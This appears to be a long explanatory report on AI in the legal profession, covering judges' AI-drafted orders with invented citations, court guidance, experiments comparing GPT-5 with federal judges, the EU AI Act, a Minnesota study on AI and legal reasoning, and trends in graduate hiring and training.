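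Taking part in the Advisory AI Growth Lab could help the SRA see such faults more clearly. The British government launched the scheme in June 2026 to help organisations test AI products, and chose legal services as its first sector. The government's announcement, *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026), says the SRA will provide support alongside the Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal regulators, and the regulators for licensed conveyancers and data protection. The Legal Services Board says companies will be able to test products in real-world conditions, under regulatory supervision, before bringing them to market. Taking part does not change the legal requirements or count as approval.

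Because the lab only advises, it cannot make a firm delay a launch, but it could let the regulators compare firms that rely on the same technology. Conclusive's system is built on a frontier AI model, and Garfield uses a large language model within its fixed rules. If several firms depend on one developer's model, an update that makes the model worse at reading contracts would affect all their clients on the same day, however carefully each firm had written its own code. The SRA could ask all the firms it licenses which model they use and what they would do if that model changed suddenly.

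## When judges use AI

Suppose the furniture company ends its contract, the supplier sues, and the judge has an AI system draft her ruling. The draft quotes a sentence that the operations manager never wrote as his. If the company's own lawyer had made this mistake, the manager could have corrected the draft, and the supplier's lawyer could have challenged it before the judge relied on it. But normally nobody outside a judge's office sees a ruling until it takes effect, and the losing side then has to pay for an appeal. Neither company chose this judge or can dismiss her, and in England and the United States they generally cannot sue her for a careless mistake.

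A ruling can also affect people outside the case, since later courts may follow it. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, US senator Chuck Grassley argued that the binding force of rulings is a reason to hold federal judges to a higher standard than lawyers.

Many judges already use AI. *From Process to Evidence* cites a random-sample survey of 112 federal judges in which more than 60% reported using at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 30% reported using AI for legal research. Some judges disclose their use. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an appeals judge who said in his opinion that he had asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy.

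### The Neals and Wingate orders

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix. The opinion attributed false quotations to the defendants and to earlier rulings, and reported that some courts had refused to dismiss cases they had in fact dismissed. The defendants' lawyers wrote to the court on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

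In a letter to the federal courts' administrators, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT to research a draft without permission and without telling anyone. His office banned generative AI, but he had announced the ban only orally. Every draft was supposed to go through several levels of review, including a citation check, but this one was entered on the public record before any review took place.

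On 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, his order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law, and referred to four people who appear nowhere in the case. After the state's lawyers pointed out the problems, Wingate replaced the order on 23 July, removed the original from public view and described the mistakes as "clerical".

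Wingate (2025) later disclosed that a law clerk, a lawyer who helps a judge with research and drafting, had used the AI search tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant". He gave almost the same explanation as Neals, that an early draft had gone out without the usual review. Neither judge said in his letter whether he had read the draft himself.

Neals put his ban in writing and added to his review process. Putting the ban in writing might not have stopped an intern who was already ignoring both his rule and the law school's. The ban is also incomplete, since Neals notes that ordinary research tools, including his citation checker, now contain AI that users cannot avoid. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors thought courts would gain more by embracing the technology.

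Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and his staff attach a printed copy of every case cited. The printouts should expose an invented case, but they would not have exposed most of the errors in his order, which concerned the parties, the witnesses and the words of a statute. To catch those errors, his clerks would also have to attach the statute and cite a page of the court file for every statement of fact.

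Better review would not have helped with a draft that was never reviewed. The court's filing system could address this by blocking publication of an order until the judge has personally released that exact document.

Courts could also guard against errors by showing the parties a draft. The higher English courts often send a judgment to both sides' lawyers in confidence shortly before releasing it, so that they can point out typing errors and wrong references. In both American cases the parties' lawyers found the errors, so they would probably have found them in a draft too. An urgent order cannot always wait for this check, but the CorMedix opinion probably could have.

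The Mississippi case shows that litigants can suffer for a court's mistakes. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 a federal appeals court set aside a later injunction that Wingate had issued against the same law and ordered a different judge to take over. The teachers' federation and the other challengers lost their injunction and have to continue before a new judge, although they had not invented the names and quotations.

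The appeals court wrote of "extraordinarily grave errors" (Overley, 2026, *'Grave Errors'*), but AI was not its only complaint. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the court also accused Wingate, or "its AI agent", of ignoring and manipulating the law, apparently to satisfy a policy agenda, and found that an observer might question the impartiality of the proceedings. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that invented citations alone would lead to a judge's removal from a case.

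Dechert also describes an Oklahoma state judge who did his own research with ChatGPT and issued an order citing two cases that do not exist. A judge can still catch the error when a clerk uses AI, but if the judge is the one using it, the next person to check may be the losing side's lawyer.

### What judges may hand to AI

On 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's order, the federal courts circulated interim guidance on using AI. As the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) describes it, the guidance cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and recommends extreme caution on novel legal questions. Judges and staff should independently verify everything AI produces, and they remain accountable for it. The guidance encourages each court to consider listing the tasks for which its staff may use approved tools. It leaves judges to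 consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom.

The judiciary's October 2025 guidance for England and Wales lists summarising text, preparing presentations and administrative work as tasks for which AI is potentially useful. It advises judges against using AI to find new legal information that they cannot verify independently, and against using it for legal analysis, because public chatbots do not produce convincing reasoning. Judges are personally responsible for anything issued in their name, but they generally don't have to disclose how they prepared a judgment.

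The advice on analysis is out of date. Salinas and colleagues found that law professors usually preferred AI's answers over those of their peers, including on questions that required applying law to new facts. The advice on summaries may be too lenient, because omissions are harder to find than false citations.

A popular rule of thumb is that a judge should not let AI do anything a clerk is not allowed to do. The rule works well for some tasks. A clerk is not allowed to decide a case, so neither is AI. Judges and clerks also should not research the disputed facts of a case on the internet, because the parties would have no chance to respond. An AI tool with web search might do this without being asked, so a judge who follows the rule will turn off web search or restrict it to legal sources.

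The rule would not have prevented either of the 2025 orders. American law clerks research and draft, so both the intern and the clerk gave AI work that a clerk may do. The rule forbids some tasks but doesn't show that AI does the others well enough, or how carefully the judge should check them. It is even less useful in England, where most judges have no law clerk and write their own judgments.

AI also differs from a clerk in ways that matter more in court than in a law firm. A clerk with a financial interest in one of the parties has to stay out of the case. By the same logic, a judge hearing a lawsuit against OpenAI should not have ChatGPT draft the ruling. And a clerk with an odd view of contract law influences one judge for a year or two, whereas a model with the same view could influence hundreds of judges at once, including those who hear the appeals.

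Judges therefore need evidence about particular tools, and few can gather it alone. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin and Ho, 2026) proposes a secure test environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could try the most advanced models. Judges could also use it to check whether AI summaries of old case files leave out the documents that decided those cases.

### GPT-5 and 61 federal judges

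The best-known comparison of AI with real judges concerns a car accident. Suppose two Nebraska residents crash in Kansas, and one sues the other in a third state. The court has to choose which state's law applies, and the choice can matter a great deal if one state caps damages.

American courts have two main ways of choosing which state's law to apply. Wyoming follows a rule that applies the law of the place of the accident, which here is Kansas. South Dakota follows a standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. That points to Nebraska, where both drivers live, but the judge has to weigh the connections.

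In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges a fictitious case of this type, with realistic materials and 50 minutes to decide it. They randomly varied whether the judge was sitting in Wyoming or South Dakota, whether the accident happened in Kansas and the drivers lived in Nebraska or the reverse, and whether the facts made the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic.

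Under Wyoming's rule, about 77% of the judges applied the correct law. Under South Dakota's standard, fewer than half did, which is worse than guessing between two states. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) published under the same title, Klerman and Spamann explain that the South Dakota group tended to apply the law of the place of the accident, as if following the older rule. Sympathy made no measurable difference, but the judges leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs.

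The Chicago law professor Eric Posner and his colleague Shivam Saran later gave the same problem to AI models and published the results as *Silicon Formalism* (2026). "Formalism" is the view that judges should apply legal rules strictly, even if the result seems unfair. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports how often each model and the judges followed the law.

| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
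|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-5 applied the correct law under both the rule and the standard and, like the judges, did not favour the more sympathetic party. Only the two newest models followed the law every time, and two of the older models scored slightly below the judges.

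The test covers one question with an answer its designers could mark as correct. The original experiment was also public for years, so the newer models may have learned about it in training. Judges in a real case would have clerks, lawyers arguing both sides, and the prospect of an appeal. The result is good evidence that AI can apply a known doctrine to clear facts more reliably than a judge working alone for 50 minutes. It is much weaker evidence about cases with disputed facts or conflicting authorities, where every model in Drozdov and colleagues' test did worse.

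In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran had already tested an older model, GPT-4o, on a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had shown the same pattern, while sympathy, not precedent, had strongly affected the judges. Posner and Saran tried different prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but none worked.

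### Whether judges should always follow the rule

On one reading of these experiments, AI applies the law more faithfully than judges do, which would benefit litigants. Two people with identical injuries should not receive different amounts because their cases went to different judges. People can also plan better if courts follow the law. On this reading, a judge who gets the choice of law right about half the time has a serious problem that AI could help fix.

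On the other reading, judges' departures from rules are part of judging. Legislators cannot foresee every case, so a rule will sometimes produce a result that nobody would defend, and a judge can avoid it. According to Computertrends, Posner and Saran regard this apparent weakness of human judges as a strength. They also point out that a standard gives judges some freedom, so a departure from the expected answer may not be a mistake. In a 2026 lecture about the experiments, Posner said the models behaved like law students and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges.

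The car accident experiment only modestly supports the second reading. If judges had departed from the law to be fair, they should have done so more often when the law hurt the more sympathetic party, and they did not. Judges who applied South Dakota law as though it were Wyoming's seem to have acted more from habit than from sympathy. The best evidence of deliberate departure is that some judges avoided the cap on damages, which fits their slight lean towards plaintiffs. Sympathy did matter in the war crimes experiment, but that is not obviously desirable, because the defendant's sympathetic portrayal was irrelevant to the legal question.

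History supports the second reading better. Until the 1960s, nearly all American courts applied the law of the place where the accident happened. In *Babcock v. Jackson* (1963), New York's highest court heard the case of a New York passenger injured in a New Yorker's car during a weekend trip to Ontario, whose law barred her from suing the driver. The court abandoned the rule and let her sue. An AI judge that followed the law in 100% of cases would have dismissed her suit, and South Dakota might have no "most significant relationship" standard today.

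But the New York court departed from the rule openly, gave its reasons, and had the authority to change the law, unlike a trial judge who quietly applies the wrong state's law. Both readings are therefore compatible with the same use of AI. The judge would reach a provisional view, then ask a model what the established law requires, and explain any difference in the ruling. An appeals court could then tell mistakes from deliberate departures. Judges might depart from the law less often if they had to explain themselves, and some of the departures they gave up would have been good ones.

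Posner doubts that AI will replace judges. One of his reasons, as reported by the University of Chicago Law School, is that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its decision. But he thinks the same of human judges, whose published reasoning he says often differs from their real motives, and this weakens his objection. His preference for human judges is clearest in evenly balanced cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

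Other objections would remain even if AI made no mistakes. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, calls accuracy, transparency and accountability the "easy" problems, because one can at least imagine solving them. The hard problem is whether law made by a machine would be legitimate even if the machine reproduced human legal reasoning perfectly. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* argues that courts produce more than rulings and their justifications, so a machine that matched a judge's rulings could still change the legal system. For example, trial courts train appeal judges, and a judge who has to enforce a bad law every week may persuade legislators to change it.

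Better test scores cannot settle Avery's question, but they do strengthen one objection to letting only humans decide, which is that some litigants will lose cases that a model would have decided correctly.

### The EU's AI Act and Italy's Article 15

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. The category also includes systems intended for similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. It excludes purely administrative uses, such as removing names from published rulings.

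Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as appropriate, the person overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. She must also be able to ignore or reverse the output and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

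A judge using such a system could disagree with it, but Article 14 does not guarantee her the time to find out whether she should. A court could comply with the article and still expect her to approve forty AI-drafted rulings a day.

The Act also exempts systems that perform only a preparatory or narrow procedural task and do not materially influence the decision. The developer itself assesses whether a system meets these conditions. A tool that indexes and searches a case file might qualify, because searching looks like preparation. But if its search misses the manager's two emails, it may influence the outcome more than a tool that drafts the whole ruling from a complete file.

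General chatbots raise another difficulty because the category depends on a system's intended use. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT specifically for deciding cases, so an intern's secret use of it, as in New Jersey, would probably not make OpenAI responsible for meeting Article 14. A court that officially adopted a chatbot for this purpose might take on the developer's duties.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027. European courts that adopt AI before then will have to rely on national law and their own rules.

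In Italy, Article 15 of Law 132 of 2025 already provides that whenever a court uses AI, the judge alone decides how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess the facts and evidence, and what ruling to give. The Ministry of Justice regulates the use of AI to organise the courts, simplify judicial work and handle administration. Until the AI Act is fully implemented, the Ministry also authorises the testing and use of AI in the ordinary courts, so the EU's postponement probably extends the period in which it does this.

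The EU AI Act regulates the AI system but does not specify how much of a judge's reasoning the system may do. Article 15 of Italy's AI law reserves particular decisions for a human, which makes it clearer than Article 13 of the same law, which requires a lawyer's own work to "predominate". Under Article 15, an Italian judge could not let GPT-5 choose between Kansas and Nebraska law, however well it did in Posner and Saran's test.

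A judge could still ask an AI model for its answer and adopt it, which makes Article 15 hard to enforce. Italian judges must give written reasons, which ordinarily let an appeals court see how a judge weighed the evidence, but a model can now write those reasons too. To know whether the judge made the decision herself, the appeals court would need to know what she had read and concluded before she saw the model's draft.

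## How future supervisors learn the work that AI now does

A judge can reach her own conclusion before reading a model's draft only if she has learned how. The same is true of the partner who reviews the letter to the furniture company's supplier. She probably learned the way the associate on that file does, by reading rulings on material breach, drafting a note of advice, and having a partner ask why it left out the emails. If AI now does that work, firms could eventually run short of people who can check its output.

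The worry is that supervising legal work takes experience, that lawyers get this experience from junior work, and that AI is taking over that junior work.

There is fairly good evidence that experience helps supervisors catch errors. In *Cork v Smith*, the judge caught the invented rule because he knew the field well enough to be surprised by it. In the mammography experiment, wrong AI suggestions misled the most experienced radiologists less often than the least experienced. But experience isn't enough, because the senior associate in *Cork v Smith* also had reason to doubt the rule and still approved the letter.

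The claim that junior work produces this experience is plausible but largely untested. The law professor Mark Lemley told Fortune (2025) that lawyers get good instincts for legal argument by "getting the reps in". Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, also thinks that routine research and document review develop judgement, according to Legal Cheek's *Tighter deadlines, fewer billable hours and ‘supercharged’ imposter syndrome* (2026). Lorie Almon, who chairs the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, is more doubtful. She says in Runyon's *How AI is hollowing out the legal profession's judgment pipeline* (2026) that the profession has inferred causation from correlation, and that nobody has shown which parts of an apprenticeship are essential.

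Every partner once did junior work, but this doesn't show that the work gave them good judgement, because the people who left did it too. SurePoint's *Law School Hiring Report* (2026) finds that only about half of new associates at America's 200 highest-earning firms stay for three years. Partners may have good judgement partly because firms keep the people who have it. It is also unclear which parts of junior work teach the most. The associate on the furniture file reads nine rulings, has her draft corrected, hears the partner talk to the client, and later finds out what the supplier did. If she learns mostly from the corrections, AI could do the reading without much loss, but if she learns mostly from the reading, a firm that hands it to AI makes a serious mistake, even if it keeps the corrections.

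AI has taken over some junior work, though less than its performance would suggest. Droit-inc's *Plus d'un jeune avocat sur deux utilise l'IA régulièrement au travail* (2026) reports on a survey of 409 Canadian lawyers who graduated in 2022. It found that 54% used AI regularly, 30% had it but rarely used it, and 16% didn't use it. Those in law firms used it mainly for summarising information (57%), legal research (54%) and drafting (41%), the tasks that Lemley and Lord Sales had in mind. The survey ended in January 2026, so these figures are probably too low now. Of the lawyers surveyed, 97% had studied without AI, and today's students may arrive at a firm without that grounding.

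### The Minnesota trial

The best evidence on whether using AI weakens a lawyer's own reasoning comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), by Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz. In autumn 2025 they gave about 100 second- and third-year students at the University of Minnesota a series of tasks on an obscure subject, servitudes on personal property. These are conditions that bind later owners of a movable object. For example, a manufacturer might try to forbid any owner of its chairs from reselling them.

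The researchers randomly assigned the students to use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start or only for the final revision. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, gives the tasks and time limits.

| Task | Time limit | Early-AI group | Late-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo setting out the legal rule, from five sources | 75 minutes | Gemini | No AI |
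| Answer six multiple-choice questions, without sources | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a second memo applying the rule to a client's facts | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Gemini | Gemini |

In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, a May 2026 interview, Schwarcz explains that the early group did more than copy an answer. The researchers told these students to upload the sources and ask Gemini for the rule, then read the sources, check the answer against them and ask follow-up questions.

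Using AI improved students' first memos by 50% to 70% and helped them finish faster, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that these students would do worse once they lost access to AI, because they would have engaged less with the sources. Instead, the students who had used AI wrote better second memos than the other group, and the researchers found no loss of comprehension.

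When the researchers controlled for the quality of each student's first memo, the early users' advantage disappeared. Schwarcz concludes that AI helped the early users understand the rule, and that they retained this understanding without the tool. That makes sense, because a student who already knows how the parts of a rule fit together can spend her hour on the client's facts.

Another explanation is possible, because students could consult their first memo while writing the second. A student with a better first memo would probably write a better second one even if she understood no more than the others, and adjusting for the quality of the first memo would remove that advantage too. The multiple-choice questions test understanding better because students answered them without sources, but finding no harm there is weaker evidence than finding a benefit. Whether students gained understanding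 or just a better memo to consult matters to a firm, because a good memo helps an associate with one file, while understanding also helps her in the client meeting and on the next file.

Revision went less well. In the trial mentioned earlier, students with strong memos often made them worse by revising them with AI, though Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that students with weaker memos improved theirs. Schwarcz had expected everyone to improve. He suspects that students were tired after nearly three hours, had too little time, and missed small changes of wording that made a precise sentence vague. He calls this speculation, and the trial cannot confirm it because no group revised without AI. Luck in the marking could also explain some of the pattern, since memos that got a lucky high mark the first time would tend to score lower the second time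 even if revision made them no worse.

### Why one session says little about a career

The students applied a rule they had summarised an hour or two earlier, but a supervisor has to notice what is missing from advice on a question she may never have studied. Schwarcz says his students will forget most of the contract law he teaches, and that he mainly wants them to keep the ability to learn new law. To test whether AI affects that ability, the researchers would have had to let one group rely on it for months and then have everyone learn an unfamiliar subject without it. Even Autor's trial with patent lawyers lasted only ninety days.

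The participants had also completed at least a year of law school, so they already knew how to compare a summary with a ruling. Schwarcz accepts that a different design might have produced the harm he predicted. A better model could also change the result. If its summaries are nearly always right, students may stop checking them against the sources, and checking may be how the participants learned the rule.

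A large law firm could run a longer trial by randomly choosing half of its new associates to write their first drafts without AI for a year, then giving all of them the same flawed memos and counting the flaws each group finds. Schwarcz thinks his kind of experiment needs at least about 100 participants. SurePoint lists ten American firms that each hired 125 or more graduates in 2025, so any of them could run the trial alone.

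In September 2026 a federal judge in New York warned that young lawyers who rely too heavily on AI may not develop properly, which would eventually hurt clients. The warning came in *Hill v. Foundation Media*, a copyright case that a man without a lawyer had brought and lost. According to Duane Morris, Judge Arun Subramanian ordered the winning side's lead lawyer to declare whether several quotations and a citation in a brief came from unchecked AI use. On 29 September he decided against sanctions but called the episode a "wakeup call". He suggested that firms consider having a human prepare the first draft, and cautioned clients against demanding AI-assisted briefs merely to save money.

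The order is weak evidence about how lawyers learn, because its remarks on training are advice and nothing in the case showed that poor training had caused the errors. But it doesn't conflict with the trial, which covered only one afternoon, because the judge was worried about years of reliance.

The trial suggests a risk in the judge's proposal. Every student wrote the second memo unaided and then revised it with AI, and strong memos got worse in revision. Roughly the same thing would happen at a firm that followed the proposal and then let AI polish the draft. An associate with a good draft would probably do better to ask the AI what she has missed and make any changes herself.

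### Three counts of graduate hiring

Training only helps the people firms hire, and the figures on hiring appear to conflict. Graduate hiring at the 100 largest American firms fell by 22% in 2025, according to a count by the research company Firm Prospects cited in Realtid's *Var tredje junior jurist rädd att förlora jobbet till AI*, a Swedish report on Bloomberg Law's coverage. *Employment for the Class of 2025* (Gray and Taylor, 2026) reports a fall of 7.5% at firms with more than 500 lawyers, the first since the class of 2014. SurePoint finds no fall among the 200 highest-earning firms.

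| Source | Firms covered | Graduates hired, 2024 | Graduates hired, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm Prospects, in Realtid | 100 largest | 5,917 | 4,613 | −22% |
| Gray and Taylor | More than 500 lawyers | About 7,130 | 6,588 | −7.5% |
| SurePoint | 200 highest-earning | 7,417 | 7,426 | +0.1% |

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Gray and Taylor work for the National Association for Law Placement (NALP), which records what each graduating class is doing ten months after graduation. If a 2024 graduate clerks for a judge for a year and joins a firm in 2025, NALP counts her as a clerk, but a company that counts hires by calendar year may count her as a 2025 hire. Mergers also affect NALP's figures. If two firms of 300 lawyers merge, all their graduates move into NALP's largest category even though neither firm has hired more people, so the fall at firms that were already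 that large could be greater than 7.5%.

Definitions of firm size cannot explain the difference between the other two counts. If both were right and measured the same thing, the second hundred firms would have increased their graduate hiring from about 1,500 to about 2,813, or by 88%, in a single year. So large an increase is hard to believe, so the two companies must be identifying new graduates differently. Their counts of laterals (lawyers who move from one firm to another) are much closer. For the 200 highest-earning firms in 2025, Firm Prospects (2026) counts 7,686 lateral associates and SurePoint counts 7,852.

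Firm Prospects also finds a steep fall in graduate hiring outside the largest firms. The Law Reporters' *US Law Firms Increasingly Favour Experienced Lateral Hires Over Fresh Graduates* (2026) reports that the company counted 24,441 associate hires in 2025, down 5%. The ABA Journal's *Firms are pivoting toward associates with more experience, new report says* reports that the company tracks 4,000 firms and that the share of associates hired straight from law school fell from 46% to 38%. Together, these figures imply that graduate hiring fell by a little over a fifth. But NALP finds that the number of graduates in private practice fell by only 4.5%, from 20,810 to 19,869.

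NALP's count deserves the most weight. *Strong Entry-Level Legal Employment Persists Despite Sharp Drop in Federal Government* (NALP, 2026) reports covering more than 97% of graduates from accredited American law schools, so its figures depend less on whether a company has found a new associate's profile. Hiring at the largest firms probably fell, but by much less than 22%.

### How much of the fall is due to AI

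The class of 2025 was also 7% smaller than the class of 2024. Firms with more than 500 lawyers hired about 18% of each class, so a graduate's chance of joining one barely changed. This doesn't prove that the smaller class caused the fall in hiring, since these firms usually have more applicants than places, but it makes the fall look less like firms cutting back on graduates.

The timing also makes AI less likely to be the main cause. Large American firms mostly recruit people who worked for them as students in the summer before their final year. For the class of 2025, that was the summer of 2024, and firms would have chosen most of those students in 2023. In the first GPT-4 trial, also in 2023, students worked somewhat faster with AI, but the quality of their work improved little. Firms may have expected AI to improve, but it could not yet do most of an associate's job.

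Firms had also hired unusually many graduates after the pandemic. SurePoint's count peaked at 9,247 in 2021 and has stayed between about 7,400 and 7,650 since. Gray does not settle whether the latest fall is another correction or the start of a lasting change that AI is partly causing. Leipold, in *The Job Market for New Law Grads Has Always Been About Supply*, more readily attributes the contraction at large firms to uncertainty about AI. Government cuts reduced the total number of jobs, but not the number at large firms, as the federal government hired 37% fewer graduates from the class of 2025.

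Surveys of employers don't show that AI has caused widespread hiring cuts. In Relativity's *Most Legal Professionals Say AI Has Not Yet Changed Hiring* (2026), 57.9% of respondents said AI had not affected hiring, 24.2% reported an increase and 9.2% a decrease. Relativity sells legal software. Its question also covered all hiring, so a firm that replaced two graduates with three engineers could report an increase. A Citi survey that SurePoint cites found that 86% of large firms planned to employ more associates by 2027, but only 35% planned to hire larger first-year classes.

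In a Bloomberg Law survey of 1,082 lawyers, published in November 2026 and reported by Realtid, 36% of junior associates feared that AI would replace them, compared with 16% of partners. These figures measure only anxiety, and partners have a reason to be calm because they share in the profits if AI does an associate's work more cheaply.

According to Leipold, in *NALP*, summer classes at the largest firms in 2025 were the smallest since 2012. A shortage of candidates may be part of the reason, since those students belong to a small graduating class. The next two graduating classes are considerably larger and will provide a better test. If firms keep hiring fewer graduates as the supply grows, a shortage of candidates cannot be the reason.

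### Ten years later

Suppose a profession consists of ten firms that each hire 100 graduates a year, and 40% of those graduates are still practising ten years later. The class of 2026 will then supply 400 lawyers with ten years' experience in 2036, or 40 for each firm. If each firm hires only 80 graduates, the class will supply 320.

In 2036 a firm that has 32 of these lawyers and needs 40 can hire eight from a rival, but that leaves the rival with 24. The profession still has 320 however often the lawyers change firms. Each firm could make up for one small class by hiring 120 graduates in 2027, who would have nine years' experience in 2036, but firms couldn't make up for ten small classes in a row that way.

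Hiring and job counts can also fail to show the problem. Suppose the firms hire all 1,000 graduates, but a fifth of them spend their early years forwarding AI drafts and never learn to judge one. The profession will still have 400 lawyers with ten years' experience in 2036, but only 320 of them will be able to supervise well.

Each firm has a reason to let other firms train graduates. It pays for new graduates while they are slow, and about half leave within three years. A lateral associate, hired from another firm, arrives with some of that training already paid for. SurePoint, Firm Prospects and a NALP Foundation survey of 141 firms (reported by FindLaw) all find that firms hired more lateral associates than new graduates in 2025. AI may not be the reason, because SurePoint found the same in 2021 and 2022. But laterals are about as likely to leave as graduates, since 52% of them stay for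 three years, compared with 49% of graduates from the most prestigious law schools and 54% of other graduates.

Whether 320 supervisors would be too few depends on what AI can do in 2036. Recent progress makes it quite possible that AI will need so little supervision by then that 320 is plenty. But training too many lawyers would waste some money and leave firms with people who can do other work, while a shortage would take years to make up because a new class would need that long to learn. That is a good reason to keep training people while nobody knows how many supervisors the profession will need.

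### Drafting without AI

The simplest remedy is to keep AI away from beginners. Schwarcz bans it for his first-year students and examines them without it, because he thinks they need to learn to spot ambiguity and answer counterarguments before they can use AI well. Lord Sales suggests that as AI improves, some lawyers may need to train without it. Steele (2026) reports in *'Read The Cases'* that a federal judge in Connecticut has barred his interns from using generative AI.

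No trial has yet shown that such bans produce better lawyers. The Minnesota trial is some evidence against a complete ban for students who have finished their first year, because those who worked without AI wrote worse first and second memos. It doesn't show whether first-year students would benefit too, and Schwarcz admits that he has no data to support his own ban. Bans are also hard to enforce, as Judge Neals found with his intern.

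A narrower rule would cost less. Duane Morris proposes reserving for juniors the work that teaches them to identify issues, choose authorities or build a case, and letting AI do routine work that someone can check mechanically. On the furniture file, the associate could let AI build the table of delivery dates. She would then read the rulings on material breach and write half a page on the manager's emails before seeing any AI answer. She and the partner could then discuss any differences between her view and the AI's.

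### Checking AI work as training

Associates already do much of the checking of AI output, according to Bloomberg Law's survey. In a Reddit discussion described by Legal Cheek, a senior associate asked a first-year to check whether the sources in an AI-drafted brief supported it, and the sources did not. That first-year probably learned something about reading cases, but another contributor worried that juniors were becoming little more than a "well paid AI prompter".

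The best support for this remedy is the Minnesota trial, in which the early users checked an AI answer against its sources and then did well without AI. But every group that used AI was told to check it, so the trial cannot show that checking helped. Checking can also train the wrong skill. An associate who spends a year confirming that citations exist becomes good at finding invented cases, which the best tools now rarely produce, but gets no practice at noticing missing arguments.

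An associate also needs to find out what she missed. When a partner rewrote the risk paragraph in her note, she could see how the partner's judgement differed from hers. If she approves an AI memo that leaves out the manager's emails and nobody notices, she wrongly concludes that the memo was fine. The partner could occasionally remove an important point from a memo before she checks it, then show her the original the same day. This would train her and measure her progress, and take the partner only a few minutes.

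### Simulations and placements

Simulation applies the same idea to a whole case. A firm could give its associates an old file whose outcome it knows, have them advise the client, and then reveal what happened. They would learn in a day an outcome that might take two years to emerge in a real dispute. Brigham Young University's law school runs "academies" in which students work through mock trials and deals inside law firms' offices, and in 2026 it moved them to the first semester. SurePoint describes them as a way to help students discover which kind of law they like, but gives no evidence that they improve judgement. Runyon reports that AI-based simulations have shown early promise but cites no results.

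Longer placements are closer to the old apprenticeship. Runyon describes a programme at Northeastern University where every student does nearly a year of full-time legal work before graduating. In a New Hampshire programme, students can qualify through supervised practice instead of the usual two-day bar exam. Both let students see real clients and the consequences of advice. But if the host firm uses AI for research and drafting, a student may spend the placement watching it work. A law school would need to agree with the firm in advance which tasks the student will do herself.

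### Who pays for the training

All of these remedies take time. Runyon cites Thomson Reuters research in which lawyers are expected to save five hours a week through AI. In *Use time saved by AI to train junior lawyers*, Tripathi reports that Delhi High Court judge Tejas Karia urges law firms to use such savings for training. Two of those hours a week would give an associate about 90 hours a year, enough to write perhaps 20 short notes of advice and discuss each one with a partner.

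Firms that bill by the hour have little reason to give junior lawyers time for practice, because they can't charge clients for it. One of the junior lawyers in the Reddit discussion used AI to cut a couple of hours of document summaries to 20 minutes, and then struggled to bill enough hours. Another had two hours to finish documents that used to take a day or two. Neither seems to have been given any of the saved time for learning. These complaints are anonymous, but they are consistent with the incentives of hourly billing.

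Clients could change those incentives. Duane Morris suggests that companies ask their law firms which assignments the firms reserve for developing junior lawyers. But a company that also demands the full saving from AI is asking the firm to pay for that training from its own profits. The company could instead let the firm keep part of the saving if the firm spends it on supervised practice and can show what its associates did.

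## How legal practice could be disrupted suddenly

A firm that trains supervisors must survive for years before it benefits. A law firm's profit can fall much faster than its revenue. A large firm can close within weeks of looking healthy, and one very large firm did close suddenly in 2026. Courts could take in more claims than they can decide, and American courts are receiving many more claims from people without lawyers. One AI supplier's failure could stop work at many firms on the same day. A collapse in fees and a simultaneous AI failure across the profession are still mostly conjecture.

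### Fewer billable hours, same costs

Suppose a partner bills her clients £1.2 million a year, and her four associates bill £2.88 million between them. Salaries, rent, insurance and software cost £2.2 million, which leaves a profit of £1.88 million. If AI then cuts the associates' billable hours by 30% and costs stay the same, revenue falls by 21%, but profit falls by 46%, to about £1.02 million.

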